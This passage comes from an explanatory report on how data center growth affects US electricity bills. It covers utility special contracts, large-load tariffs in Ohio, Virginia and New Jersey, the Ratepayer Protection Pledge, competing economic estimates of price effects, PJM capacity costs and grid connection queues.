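The paper is less certain about special contracts, because most of them are secret. A special contract is a private deal between a utility and one customer, usually at a lower price than the published rate. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on such contracts with data centers and found that commissions often approved them in short orders with little analysis, kept the terms confidential and heard from few other parties. If the price doesn't cover the utility's costs, the utility can ask in its next rate case to recover the shortfall from its other customers. A household would have to spend a great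 deal on lawyers and analysts to find out whether this had happened, and would gain a few dollars a year.

The clearest documented case of a utility shifting costs from a large customer to others involved Duke Energy and an existing customer that was not a data center. Duke gave the customer a $325 million discount to keep its business from a cheaper rival, and internal documents showed a plan to raise other customers' rates to cover it. The documents came out only because the rival sued. Utilities therefore have the incentive and opportunity to shift costs, but this case doesn't establish how many data center contracts are priced below cost. Martin and Peskoe accept that a utility could also overcharge a data center to help other customers, but they doubt it would attract many data centers that way.

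Kentucky's commission does better. Its guidelines allow discounts only when the utility has spare generation, limit them to five years, and require a price above the extra cost of serving the customer. The commission used them to reject a contract with a cryptocurrency company. Mississippi, by contrast, took away its regulators' authority to review contracts between utilities and data centers.

### The reply that new sales spread fixed costs

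Utilities and developers answer that most of a grid's costs are already fixed and that a large new customer helps pay them. *Tailored for Scale* (Riu, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consulting firm E3, makes this argument.

Suppose the existing system in the example costs $1.5 billion a year in fixed charges, all paid by the other customers before the data center arrives. Afterward the total, including the new line, is $1.53 billion, and the data center pays a tenth of it, or $153 million. The others now pay $1.377 billion, which is $123 million a year less than before, even though they are paying nine tenths of the cost of a line they didn't need.

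The result changes if the system has no spare generation. Suppose the utility must also build 600 megawatts of gas plants, to cover the data center and a reserve, at $2,500 per kilowatt. That adds $1.5 billion of investment, which costs $150 million a year at the same first-year rate as the line. The annual total rises to $1.68 billion, and other customers pay nine tenths of it, or $1.512 billion, which is $12 million more than they paid before. With these numbers, other customers lose once new investment for the data center exceeds about $1.7 billion. Both camps can cite real utilities on their side of that threshold, and the capacity shortage in PJM suggests that more utilities are crossing it.

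The ESIG's *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, a primer by economists at the Brattle Group, likewise finds that rates could rise or fall depending on conditions. The industry's summaries are less careful. E3 (2026), in a one-page brief bearing the name of the data center developer CloudHQ, notes that Dominion's rates were 16 percent below the national average while it served a quarter of US data center load, and suggests that the data centers helped. They may have, but data center companies choose sites partly for cheap power, so low rates could equally have attracted the data centers. Studies that measure the effect on bills have to account for this.

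Even in the favorable case, households might reasonably ask why the data center shouldn't pay the full cost of its own line as well as its tenth of the old system. Households would then save $150 million a year instead of $123 million, and the data center would pay about $180 million in the first year instead of $153 million. The increase probably wouldn't lead a company spending billions on chips to go elsewhere.

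### What a large-load tariff asks for

Martin and Peskoe propose replacing private contracts with large-load tariffs, which are published terms that apply to every very large customer. The Smart Electric Power Alliance's *What is a Large-Load Tariff?* describes them as ordinary tariffs with added assurances that the customer will use the power it asked for and keep paying for what the utility built. AEP Ohio's tariff, which Ohio's commission approved in July 2025, has been something of a model. Dominion's version, a new rate class called GS-5, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

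A size threshold determines which customers the tariff covers. AEP Ohio and Dominion both set it at 25 megawatts, though AEP Ohio's terms apply only to data centers. Among 55 tariffs and similar frameworks that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle reviewed in 2026, thresholds ranged from 0.3 to 150 megawatts, according to the American Public Power Association. A developer just over the threshold has a reason to split a site into two customers, so the tariff's wording on common ownership matters.

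The minimum contract term sets how long the customer must keep paying. Its median in that review was 12 years for tariffs proposed since 2025 and five years for older ones. AEP Ohio requires eight years after a build-up period of up to four years. Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* reports that payments during the build-up are based on 50 percent of the contracted load in the first year, then 65, 80 and 90 percent.

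The minimum payment, or minimum demand charge, applies when a data center opens but uses less power than it reserved. AEP Ohio bills for at least 85 percent of the contracted capacity, up from 65 percent under its older tariff, according to the law firm Vorys. A data center that reserves 500 megawatts and uses 200 pays delivery charges on 425. Dominion's minimum is 85 percent for transmission and distribution but 60 percent for generation, WYDaily (2025) reported. The same data center would pay Dominion for 425 megawatts of delivery and 300 megawatts of generation. The generation minimum may be lower because Dominion could sell power from the 300 megawatts the data center doesn't use to others. If those sales don't cover the cost of the 200 megawatts that the data center reserved but doesn't pay for, other customers make up the difference.

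Collateral protects the utility when a customer can't pay its minimum charge, for example because the company that signed the contract was a shell set up for one building and has gone bankrupt. AEP Ohio asks for more security from data centers that lack both a credit rating of at least A- or A3 and cash of more than ten times the collateral. The largest technology companies pass this test easily, but many developers don't, which affects who can afford to build.

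Some utilities charge customers an exit fee for leaving a contract early. At AEP Ohio, a customer can leave after eight years by giving three years' notice, or immediately by paying three years of minimum charges. Evergy's 2026 tariff in Missouri is stricter and requires a customer who leaves early to pay the minimum charges for the rest of the contract.

These clauses are still a poor match for the time utilities take to recover a line's cost. The last column of the table applies each contract length to the $300 million line, assuming the data center pays the line's full cost for the whole term.

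| Terms | Smallest customer covered | Minimum contract | Line's cost still unpaid at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio (2025) | 25 megawatts | 12 years, including build-up | $210 million |
| Dominion GS-5 (from 2027) | 25 megawatts | 14 years | $195 million |
| Ameren Missouri | 75 megawatts | 12 years | $210 million |
| New Jersey's law (2026) | set by the regulator, at most 50 megawatts | 10 years, unless the regulator changes it | $225 million |

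The Ameren terms come from Lindemann (2026), in *Database of Emerging Large-Load Tariffs (DELTa)*, and Dominion's 14 years comes from a commission official's testimony reported in Citizen Portal's *State Corporation Commission orders new GS‑5 rate class for large data‑center customers* (2026). Florida Power & Light's 2026 tariff runs for 20 years, which would still leave $150 million of the line's cost unrecovered. So the contracts protect other customers very well against a data center that never opens or fails early, but not much against one that leaves in its 15th year. The utility could close the gap by recovering the line's full cost within the contract, at $25 million a year over 12 years, or by asking for the money up front. Edison Electric Institute's *Large Load Projects and Tariffs* lists one example of upfront payment, a data center campus in Piketon, Ohio, where the developer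 SB Energy is to pay $4.2 billion for new transmission.

A separate rate class, the last of the usual clauses, changes how costs are divided. The minimums and fees only ensure that a customer pays its assigned share, which a bad formula can make too small. With data centers in their own class, a commission can see what it costs to serve them and assign them those costs. But the utility has to justify treating them differently. In August 2024 FERC rejected a proposed class for cryptocurrency operations for lack of evidence that they were riskier than other loads of similar size. Ohio's commission rejected similar objections from data center companies, concluding that data centers brought "systematic, data center industry-wide risks," according to EPRI.

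Virginia created the GS-5 rate class but postponed the hardest question, how to assign the cost of generation. The commission asked Dominion to propose a method in its 2027 case. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticized the delay. The Piedmont Environmental Council (2025), another critic of data center growth, credited the commission with going further on cost allocation than Dominion had proposed. E3 modeled a 100-megawatt data center under GS-5 and found that in most scenarios it paid more than it cost to serve. This is encouraging, but the result depends on generation costs that Virginia has not yet decided how to divide.

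### What happened in Ohio

Central Ohio used about 4,000 megawatts at its peak in 2023. AEP Ohio had agreements to connect another 4,000 megawatts of data centers by 2030 and proposals for 30,000 more, according to News From The States. The company stopped connecting new data centers while it asked the commission for different terms.

Two rival settlements followed in October 2024. According to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025), Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Data Center Coalition and a manufacturers' group backed one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the state's consumer advocate, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, backed the other. The commission adopted the second and told AEP Ohio to start connecting data centers again. In *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), the Consumers' Counsel says the technology companies'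 version would have shifted more costs onto households.

After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio cut its forecast of large loads from 30 gigawatts to 13, Utility Dive reported. Many of the requests were probably speculative, and developers dropped them once they had to sign for 12 years and post collateral. Some of the 17 gigawatts cut may have been real projects whose developers couldn't raise the collateral or preferred a state with easier terms. Nobody has published a breakdown. Ohio's manufacturers say the forecast is still inflated, and 13 gigawatts is more than three times central Ohio's peak demand in 2023.

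Even with a shorter list of requests, the tariff has limits. AEP Ohio delivers power and doesn't own plants, so the tariff's minimum payments cover wires but don't address capacity prices. Neighboring utilities raised another problem during the case. PJM spreads half the cost of large regional lines among its utilities by their share of demand. If AEP builds such lines for data centers that then use little power, its own share stays small, and customers in states such as Maryland, whom an Ohio tariff can't protect, pay the difference.

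### More tariffs, and a law in New Jersey

The Smart Electric Power Alliance, which keeps a database with North Carolina State University, counted 104 approved and proposed large-load tariffs and service rules in 37 states as of June 30, 2026. Lindemann and Haynes (2026), in *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*, had counted 77 three months earlier, of which commissions had approved 51. Utilities are now signing customers under these terms. DiGangi (2026), in *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*, reported one such deal in November at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility.

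The count is a poor measure of how well the tariffs divide costs. Louisa Eberle of the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises regulators, told Utility Dive that many states have adopted the safeguards but have not yet settled how to allocate costs, so other customers' rates might still rise.

Some legislatures have stepped in. Oregon, Minnesota, Indiana, Texas and Virginia have passed laws on how utilities treat large loads, and New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed one in July 2026, as the State of New Jersey announced. New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 796* (2026) goes further than most tariffs in several places:

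- Data centers must guarantee payment for at least 85 percent of the electricity supply they request, normally for 10 years, and post security for it.
- The state's utility regulator may create a charge that only large data centers pay, to recover stranded costs that the security doesn't cover.
- Private contracts must contain the same protections, so a data center can't negotiate its way out of them.
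- Data centers that a utility included in PJM's forecast must pay a proportionate share of PJM's backstop purchase.

The charge for stranded costs addresses the $187.5 million in the example by making the remaining data centers pay for the one that left. It would work less well if many data centers closed at once. The last provision in the list would keep backstop costs off household bills, as PJM asked the states to do.

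The law's drafting has weaknesses. The section on rates protects other customers from line costs that result "entirely or nearly entirely" from data centers. A regional line with two thirds of its capacity serving data centers might not qualify, although an earlier section uses the looser test of costs incurred "solely or primarily" for them. Data centers are also exempt from the payment guarantee and the security for any megawatts a utility approved before the law took effect.

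In the final text, a data center that procures its own capacity bears a smaller share of the backstop's costs and gets some protection from early curtailment. Utility Dive reported that the regulator could relax the payment rules for data centers that offer flexibility or bring new supply, but that clause was in an earlier version and the Senate removed it in May. The regulator has a year to write standards, and the utilities then have 180 days to file tariffs, so the first filings may come as late as January 2028.

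### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. According to the American Public Power Association, the companies said they would build, bring or buy "new or otherwise additive" generation to meet their needs and pay for the upgrades required to deliver the power. They are also to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity, and help make backup generators available in emergencies, according to TechInformed.

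On paper this is close to what Martin and Peskoe asked for. The signatories would pay whether or not they use the power, which amounts to a minimum payment of 100 percent, stricter than AEP Ohio's 85 percent. The pledge is vaguer on other points. Its phrase "otherwise additive" might cover a contract that keeps an old plant from closing, which is useful but adds no new supply. The seven signatories don't include companies like CloudHQ that build data centers and rent them out.

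The pledge's larger weakness is enforcement. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), one speaker says the signatories are "making themselves accountable" to the president and the American people. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* calls the pledge a non-regulatory agreement, and TechInformed calls it voluntary. The president can informally press companies that want federal permits, but a household whose bill goes up has no claim under the pledge. The companies also can't keep all of the pledge on their own under PJM's current auction rules.

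State commissions are in the best position to make the pledge binding, by writing it into a tariff or contract that the utility can enforce. The companies' record in such cases is mixed. Four of the seven signatories, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, opposed the settlement that became AEP Ohio's tariff. A utility that now proposes a 100 percent minimum payment could fairly cite the pledge, and the companies' response in the rate case would be a good test of how seriously they meant it.

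## Have data centers raised bills for households and factories so far?

Large-load tariffs are mostly too new to have affected many bills, but data centers have been spreading for more than a decade. In 2026 several teams of economists estimated how that growth had affected prices. One team found that it lowered household rates and others that it raised them, but most of the national estimates come to a few dollars a month either way. But in the PJM region, data centers have clearly raised wholesale costs since June 2025, and capacity auctions have already set high prices through May 2029.

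### What has happened to prices

The standard reference on recent electricity prices is *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), which the consulting firm Brattle prepared for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal laboratory. From 2019 to 2025, average prices rose 33 percent for residential customers, 26 percent for commercial customers and 27 percent for industrial customers, according to Utility Dive. After inflation, the average price across all customers was only 3 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019. Nearly all of that increase came in the final year, when prices rose 2.6 percent more than inflation.

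Prices have kept rising since. According to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026), the average household electricity price was 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, up 4.9 percent from a year earlier. At that price, a household using 811 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $148, roughly $7 more than the year before.

The national average hides large differences between places. *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026), a report by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, concludes that rates kept pace with inflation over ten years, but unevenly. In Washington, D.C., electricity costs rose 93 percent between July 2020 and July 2025, the Daily Herald reported. California's average price rose nearly 40 percent from 2021 to 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, and the state added few data centers relative to its size.

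Rhodium Group, a research firm, attributes the recent increases to volatile gas prices, spending on wires, inflation, storm repair and wildfire prevention, in a mix that varies by utility. A Columbia University review, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, lists similar causes. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported that review, but researchers without such funding largely agree on these causes.

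### When a new customer lowers the average price

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, mostly for wires and plants it has already built, and sells 20 terawatt-hours. Its customers pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour toward those costs. A new data center uses another 4 terawatt-hours. At 5 cents, it would bring in $200 million a year, so the average stays the same if serving it adds $200 million of cost. If serving it adds $100 million, the average falls to 4.6 cents, and a household using 811 kilowatt-hours a month saves about $3.40 a month. If it adds $400 million, the average rises to 5.8 cents, and the household pays about $6.80 more a month.

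A data center that eventually lowers average rates can still raise them while it fills with servers. Suppose the new equipment costs $200 million a year, but the data center uses only 2 terawatt-hours at first. The utility then has to collect $1,200 million over 22 terawatt-hours, so the average rate is about 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour until more servers arrive.

Apart from construction costs, a data center can raise other customers' bills by raising the wholesale price of electricity. If this one raises the price by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, other customers pay an extra $100 million for the 20 terawatt-hours they were already buying, which uses up half the $200 million margin. A researcher who looks only at wires could therefore conclude that this data center saves everyone money, while one who looks only at wholesale prices could conclude that it costs them money.

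### States where demand grew

A 2025 comparison of states by LBNL and Brattle found that those with growing electricity demand tended to have smaller price increases. Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) reports that the main findings still hold after the analysis was updated. Rhodium Group also found that demand growth is associated with lower prices nationally. The pattern fits the break-even example for a grid with spare capacity.

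The comparison doesn't prove that data centers lowered anyone's bill, though. Cheap power may have attracted the data centers, as with Dominion's low rates. High prices can also shrink demand, as customers cut back or leave. A utility whose sales fall from 20 terawatt-hours to 18 has to charge 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 5 to bring in as much revenue, which produces the same pattern without any data centers. The comparison also covers all growth in demand, including growth from new factories.

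PJM is the exception in LBNL's work. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) also treats it as an exception and attributes part of the jump between PJM's 2024 and 2025 delivery years to load growth, primarily from data centers. E3 has written for the industry, including the brief for CloudHQ, so this concession carries some weight.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and they use over 20 percent of its electricity. Even so, its household electricity prices rose at close to the national rate between 2015 and 2024. A 2024 study for Virginia's legislature concluded that data centers had been covering the cost of serving them, but that this might not continue without policy changes. *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*, a commentary from the free-market think tank AEI, cites the study to argue that data centers are not the main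 cause of higher bills. It also cites projections that Virginia's prices will rise 7 percent in the middle case and 25 percent in the highest. The legislative study is a fair guide to earlier years, but it was published before PJM's first expensive capacity year began.

### Estimates of cause and effect

Because companies choose where to build data centers, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, looked for something that drew data centers to certain states for reasons unrelated to power prices. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, which utilities largely fund, and Bistline works at Watershed, a climate software company. They used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state, because data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow highways. They argued that, after adjusting for population and economic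 output, the old highway plan should affect today's power prices only through data centers.

Using data for 48 states from 2015 to 2024, they estimated that doubling data center capacity lowered household prices by 3.5 percent (strictly 2.4 percent, since their coefficient applies to logarithms). The uncertainty range is 1.4 to 12.1 percent. They applied the 3.5 figure to the growth in capacity between 2019 and 2024 and concluded that data centers had cut the average household's rates by about 6 percent. But when they used only data from those years, the effect was half as large, which would make the cut about 3 percent.

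The result depends heavily on using the highway plan to predict where data centers went. When the researchers instead compared each state with itself over time, the effect was about a tenth as large. The plan is also a fairly weak predictor, though a test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a price increase. The bigger concern is that highway mileage may affect power prices in ways other than through data centers. A state with long highways is usually large and spread out, so it may have more room for wind farms, or longer lines per customer.

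Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their working paper, published by MIT's energy policy center, links data center openings between 2010 and 2024 to the prices, investment and regulatory decisions of individual utilities. A data center's arrival raised average retail rates by 2.7 percent and household rates by 2.1 percent. Average rates rose by 5.6 percent at investor-owned utilities, by less at publicly owned utilities, and not at all at cooperatives. Investment and the asset base on which regulators allow a return also grew, consistent with Martin and Peskoe's argument about utility profits. The effect was smaller where the new demand made better use of existing equipment, as in the break-even example.

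The third estimate comes from a working paper by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. The paper, described by Nordqvist (2026) in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, covers 385 data centers and 42 utilities from 2020 to 2025. The researchers estimated what prices would have been without the new data centers and found that the data centers added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to household prices, about 4 percent of the total increase over the period.

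Data centers belonging to the big technology companies had no discernible effect on prices in the researchers' sample. The increases came from colocation centers, whose owners rent space to other businesses. One possible reason is that a company building for itself can better predict how much power it will use than a landlord who still has to find tenants. Netessine disclosed that he was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026. The researchers received no funding from the companies they discuss.

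Household prices also rose less where utilities already used their equipment heavily. That is harder to explain, since a utility with idle equipment should gain the most from a new customer. Perhaps heavy use is a sign that a utility is well run or has experience serving big factories. Utilities with that experience also had smaller price increases.

All these comparisons have trouble measuring costs that cross borders. If data centers in Virginia raised PJM's capacity price by the same amount for Virginia, Maryland and New Jersey, a researcher comparing the three would see equal increases in states with many data centers and states with few, and might conclude that data centers had no effect. Watten and colleagues tested for spillovers from neighboring states, but their highway method worked very poorly for that purpose. Meeks and colleagues found larger effects in restructured markets,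 where utilities buy power instead of making it, but comparing utilities in the same market would still tend to understate the part of the effect they share.

The two papers with data through 2024 also don't cover the high capacity prices that PJM households began paying in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their result.

### Wholesale prices

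*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses the running costs of 3,368 coal, gas and oil generating units to calculate which ones the grid would need in each hour from 2021 to September 2025. It then repeats the calculation without the data centers' estimated demand. Without that demand, the grid could have left its most expensive plants off more often, and the price of power would have been lower.

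Their March version estimated the national effect at 2 to 6 percent of wholesale prices, or roughly $0.50 to $2 per megawatt-hour, by late 2025. The effect was about $5, or more than 10 percent, in the region that includes northern Virginia. It was less than $1 in Texas, which has the second-largest group of data centers, probably because Texas has built new supply faster than anywhere else. A later version raised the estimates to 6.9 percent nationally and 15 percent in northern Virginia, EconoTimes reported.

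Kay and colleagues' method can hardly produce anything but an increase, because it holds the set of power plants fixed. That leaves out plants that developers built because they expected data centers to come, and Watten and colleagues argue that much of the saving comes from this construction. Kay and colleagues also left out the cost of wires and had to guess how heavily data centers run, since about a third of sites don't publish their capacity. Their range is best read as the effect on the energy part of the bill before supply grows in response.

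In one of the paper's middle scenarios, data centers added $34.4 billion to wholesale payments from 2021 to September 2025, including what the data centers paid for their own power. Of that, $21.8 billion covered extra fuel and other running costs. The other $12.6 billion was additional profit for plants that would have run anyway and now received a higher price. About $7 billion of that profit was in regions where regulated utilities own the plants, so customers there should eventually get it back through lower rates. The remaining $5.6 billion, in market regions, stays with the plants' owners.

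Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University found much larger effects close to data centers. They estimated that data centers raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 17 percent around Dallas-Fort Worth and almost 20 percent in the southern Bay Area, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), a blog post that draws on the university's announcement and press coverage. Kay and colleagues found very little effect in Texas or California. The two results may be compatible, because Kay and colleagues treated Texas as a single market and ignored congestion on its transmission lines. When a line into Dallas is full, the city has to use more expensive local plants while power stays cheap elsewhere in the state.

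Feng and You also estimated who paid for new infrastructure, based on four large grids and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers. They put the cost linked to data center growth at $8.25 billion in 2025. Data centers paid 38 percent, and residents paid most of the other $5.13 billion. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reported that poorer rural households paid a disproportionate share.

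The 38 percent doesn't by itself mean that other customers' bills went up by $5.13 billion. A data center that pays only part of the cost of new lines may also pay toward the old ones, which can leave other customers better off, as in the earlier example of a $300 million line. But transmission investment on the four grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34 billion in 2025. New costs on that scale make it less likely that data centers' payments toward old lines make up for what they don't pay toward new ones.

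### PJM since June 2025

In PJM, wholesale power cost $56.7 billion in the first part of 2026, 46 percent more than a year earlier. The region's market monitor attributed 9 percent of that cost, about $5.1 billion, to data centers, according to Howland (2026), *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*.

The total rose by about $18 billion, so even if all of the $5.1 billion were new, data centers would explain less than 30 percent of the increase. Most of the rest came from other causes, including the winter's cold weeks. The monitor probably understates data centers' share, however. Its calculation for the first half of 2026, the $11 per megawatt-hour described earlier, counts only their effect on capacity prices, and Kay and colleagues' work suggests that they raise energy prices too.

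PJM's own rules, rather than data centers, may explain part of the increase. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt PJM's reliability model for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They estimate that PJM undercounts the supply from its existing plants by about 4 gigawatts because it gives too little credit for the extra output of gas turbines in cold air and for recent winter-proofing. They calculate that counting this supply would have reduced the cost of the 2025/26 and 2026/27 auctions by $6.7 billion and $4.9 billion. Like the earlier estimates of the effect of PJM's rules, this one overlaps with the monitor's, so the two shouldn't be added together.

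### The estimates in dollars per month

The table converts the estimates to the monthly bill of a household that uses 811 kilowatt-hours. It applies the percentage estimates to the July 2026 price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour. The studies cover earlier years, so the dollar figures are approximate. The wholesale rows show the effect if suppliers pass on the whole increase.

| Estimate | Period and area | Effect on price | Effect on the monthly bill |
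|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 2019–2024, 48 states | 3 to 6 percent lower | $4 to $9 less |
| Rana, Kaps and Netessine | 2020–2025, 42 utilities | $1.70 per megawatt-hour higher | $1.40 more |
| Meeks and colleagues | 2010–2024, United States | 2.1 percent higher | $3 more |
| Kay and colleagues, national | late 2025 | $0.50 to $2 per megawatt-hour higher (wholesale) | $0.40 to $1.60 more |
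| Kay and colleagues, region including northern Virginia | 2024–2025 | about $5 per megawatt-hour higher (wholesale) | $4 more |
| PJM's market monitor | first half of 2026 | $11 per megawatt-hour higher (wholesale capacity) | $9 more |

Even $9 a month is about 6 percent of the bill. In most of the country, data centers are a minor reason households pay more than they did in 2019.

The range of estimates matters to companies that have promised to compensate customers for higher bills. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, says it will cover consumer price increases tied to its data centers, according to EconoTimes. Before it can keep that promise, someone has to choose among these estimates and work out Anthropic's share of the total. Under Watten and colleagues' estimate, Anthropic would owe nothing.

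### Factories

Data center growth seems to have been worse for industrial customers than for households. Rana, Kaps and Netessine estimated that new data centers added $5.40 per megawatt-hour to industrial prices, about 15 percent of the total increase and three times the effect on households. Meeks and colleagues found a larger effect on average than for households, so other customers must have seen a larger rise. A Georgia Tech working paper found that, in counties that share a utility with few neighbors, a data center's arrival raised industrial rates by 6.6 percent and household rates by 3.6 percent. Watten and colleagues found that prices fell, but much less for businesses than for households.

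Part of the gap may come from the way utilities report prices. They class data centers as commercial or industrial customers, depending on the state, so the average industrial price can include what data centers pay. If a new data center pays a higher price than the local factories, the average goes up even if the factories' bills stay the same.

But there is also reason to expect factories to be more exposed. A large plant often connects directly to the transmission lines and pays little for local wires, so energy and capacity make up most of its bill. The $11 per megawatt-hour that the monitor attributes to data centers is about 10 percent of PJM's wholesale cost of $114.50, but only about 6 percent of what an average household pays per megawatt-hour.

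A factory in PJM that draws a steady 50 megawatts and buys its capacity at the auction price would have paid about $0.5 million for capacity in the delivery year that began in June 2024, and would pay about $6 million in the current one. From January to May 2026, it would also have paid about $4.6 million more for energy than at the average 2025 price. If the factory can stop work during the five summer hours when demand on the grid is highest, it can avoid most of the next year's capacity charge. A steel mill with electric furnaces may be able to do that, but a glass plant that has to keep its furnace hot can't.

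Since 2019, household electricity prices have risen faster than industrial ones. From 2022 to 2024, household prices rose 10 percent while industrial prices fell 2 percent, according to federal data reported by the Daily Herald. Households pay far more of the cost of local wires, where much of the recent spending has gone, and factories benefit more quickly when gas gets cheaper.

Manufacturers share only some interests with data centers. In Ohio's rate case, a manufacturers' group sided with the technology companies, perhaps because a strict tariff for data centers could become a model for tariffs on other large customers. But Ohio's manufacturers object to AEP Ohio's high forecast of data center demand, which can raise their capacity costs.

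### Costs already fixed, and costs only forecast

PJM's capacity prices are set through May 2029, and the cap for the following year is only slightly higher. Unless the rules change, households there have already seen nearly all the increase from capacity that they can see before June 2030, but the higher price will stay on their bills. Transmission lines that PJM has approved will add to bills more slowly, because their owners recover the cost over decades. Utilities also asked regulators for $31 billion of rate increases in 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. Much of that is for replacing old equipment and preparing for extreme weather, so not all of it is a cost of data centers.

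Forecasts for the years after that vary widely. In their March version, Kay and colleagues projected that wholesale prices could be about 20 percent higher by 2028 with moderate construction, and about 50 percent higher if companies build everything they propose and use it heavily. The preferred estimate in the later version is 12.3 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that a study in *Environmental Research Letters* estimates wholesale costs will rise 6 to 29 percent by 2030, but that range includes the effect of cryptocurrency mining.

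Texas may be the best place to watch, since its wholesale prices have hardly moved so far. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled what would happen if all 371 data center projects announced in the state opened by 2030, with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts. Assuming new plants and lines were built at the lowest total cost, they found that household costs would rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the summer. That is about $13 a month for the household in the table, with 68 percent coming from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission.

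Many of the 371 projects will presumably never open, but even a quarter of the announced demand would cause 60 percent of the wholesale part of the increase, or 0.67 cents instead of 1.12. Building gas plants next to the data centers would help about as much, cutting the total increase to 0.92 cents.

Location made an even bigger difference to whether the grid could serve the data centers. Zhou and colleagues added 5 gigawatts of demand at one place at a time, without any new plants or lines. Around Houston, the grid failed to deliver about 35 gigawatt-hours over the season. At Childress, in northwest Texas, the shortfall was 18,700 gigawatt-hours, because the lines there couldn't carry enough power in.

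## Who gets connected to the grid first?

Developers decide whether to build a data center near Houston or at Childress partly based on where they can get a grid connection. Utilities have traditionally studied connection requests one at a time, in the order they arrived, and charged little to apply. In some places, developers have now requested several times as much power as the grid has ever delivered, and utilities can't easily tell which projects are real.

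### How a large load connects

The details vary between utilities, but the process usually has five steps.

1. The developer sends the local utility a request that gives the site, the amount of power and the date it wants to start.
2. Engineers add the new load to a computer model of the grid and look for lines that would overload or voltages that would drop too far. A data center can change its use very quickly, so some utilities also simulate what happens in those moments.
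3. The utility lists the upgrades it would need, such as a new line or transformer, and estimates their cost and how long they will take.
4. The customer signs an agreement and posts security, on terms like those of the large-load tariffs.
5. The utility builds the upgrades and switches the customer on.

In PJM's region, local utilities do most of this work. FERC said in June 2026 that developers apply to the company that owns the nearby transmission lines, that each company has its own study rules, and that PJM only checks whether the resulting local projects would harm the wider grid. Customers throughout the transmission owner's zone share the cost of the projects.

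Power plants go through a separate, more formal queue, which PJM runs itself. PJM studies plants in groups over three rounds, and after each round a developer has to decide whether to continue. The developer pays the full cost of any upgrade the grid wouldn't have needed without its plant.

The public also knows much more about the queue for power plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted roughly 8,200 projects waiting to connect at the end of 2025, with about 2,061 gigawatts of plants and batteries, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). Of the capacity in projects that applied between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025, and three quarters had been withdrawn. Projects that finished in 2025 typically took more than five years.

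Nobody seems to have published a comparable record for large loads. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, reports its queue only as total megawatts, according to *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* from LLI Radar, a private tracker. PJM has no load queue, only the submissions that utilities make each year for its forecast, as PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains.

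### What happens when asking is cheap

Suppose a part of the grid has room for 600 megawatts, and five developers, A to E, each ask for 500. A applied first and fits within the existing capacity. B needs a new $300 million line, which adds 1,000 megawatts, enough for C too. D needs a second line, which E can share.

Suppose A was only testing the market and withdraws. B no longer needs a line, but C does, and D fits on C's line, so the utility has to redo four studies. The outcome is worse if A never withdraws, because B, which may have land and financing, then waits years for a line it needs only because capacity is reserved for a data center that doesn't exist. A has no reason to withdraw if its place in the queue costs nothing to keep and might be worth a lot to a buyer.

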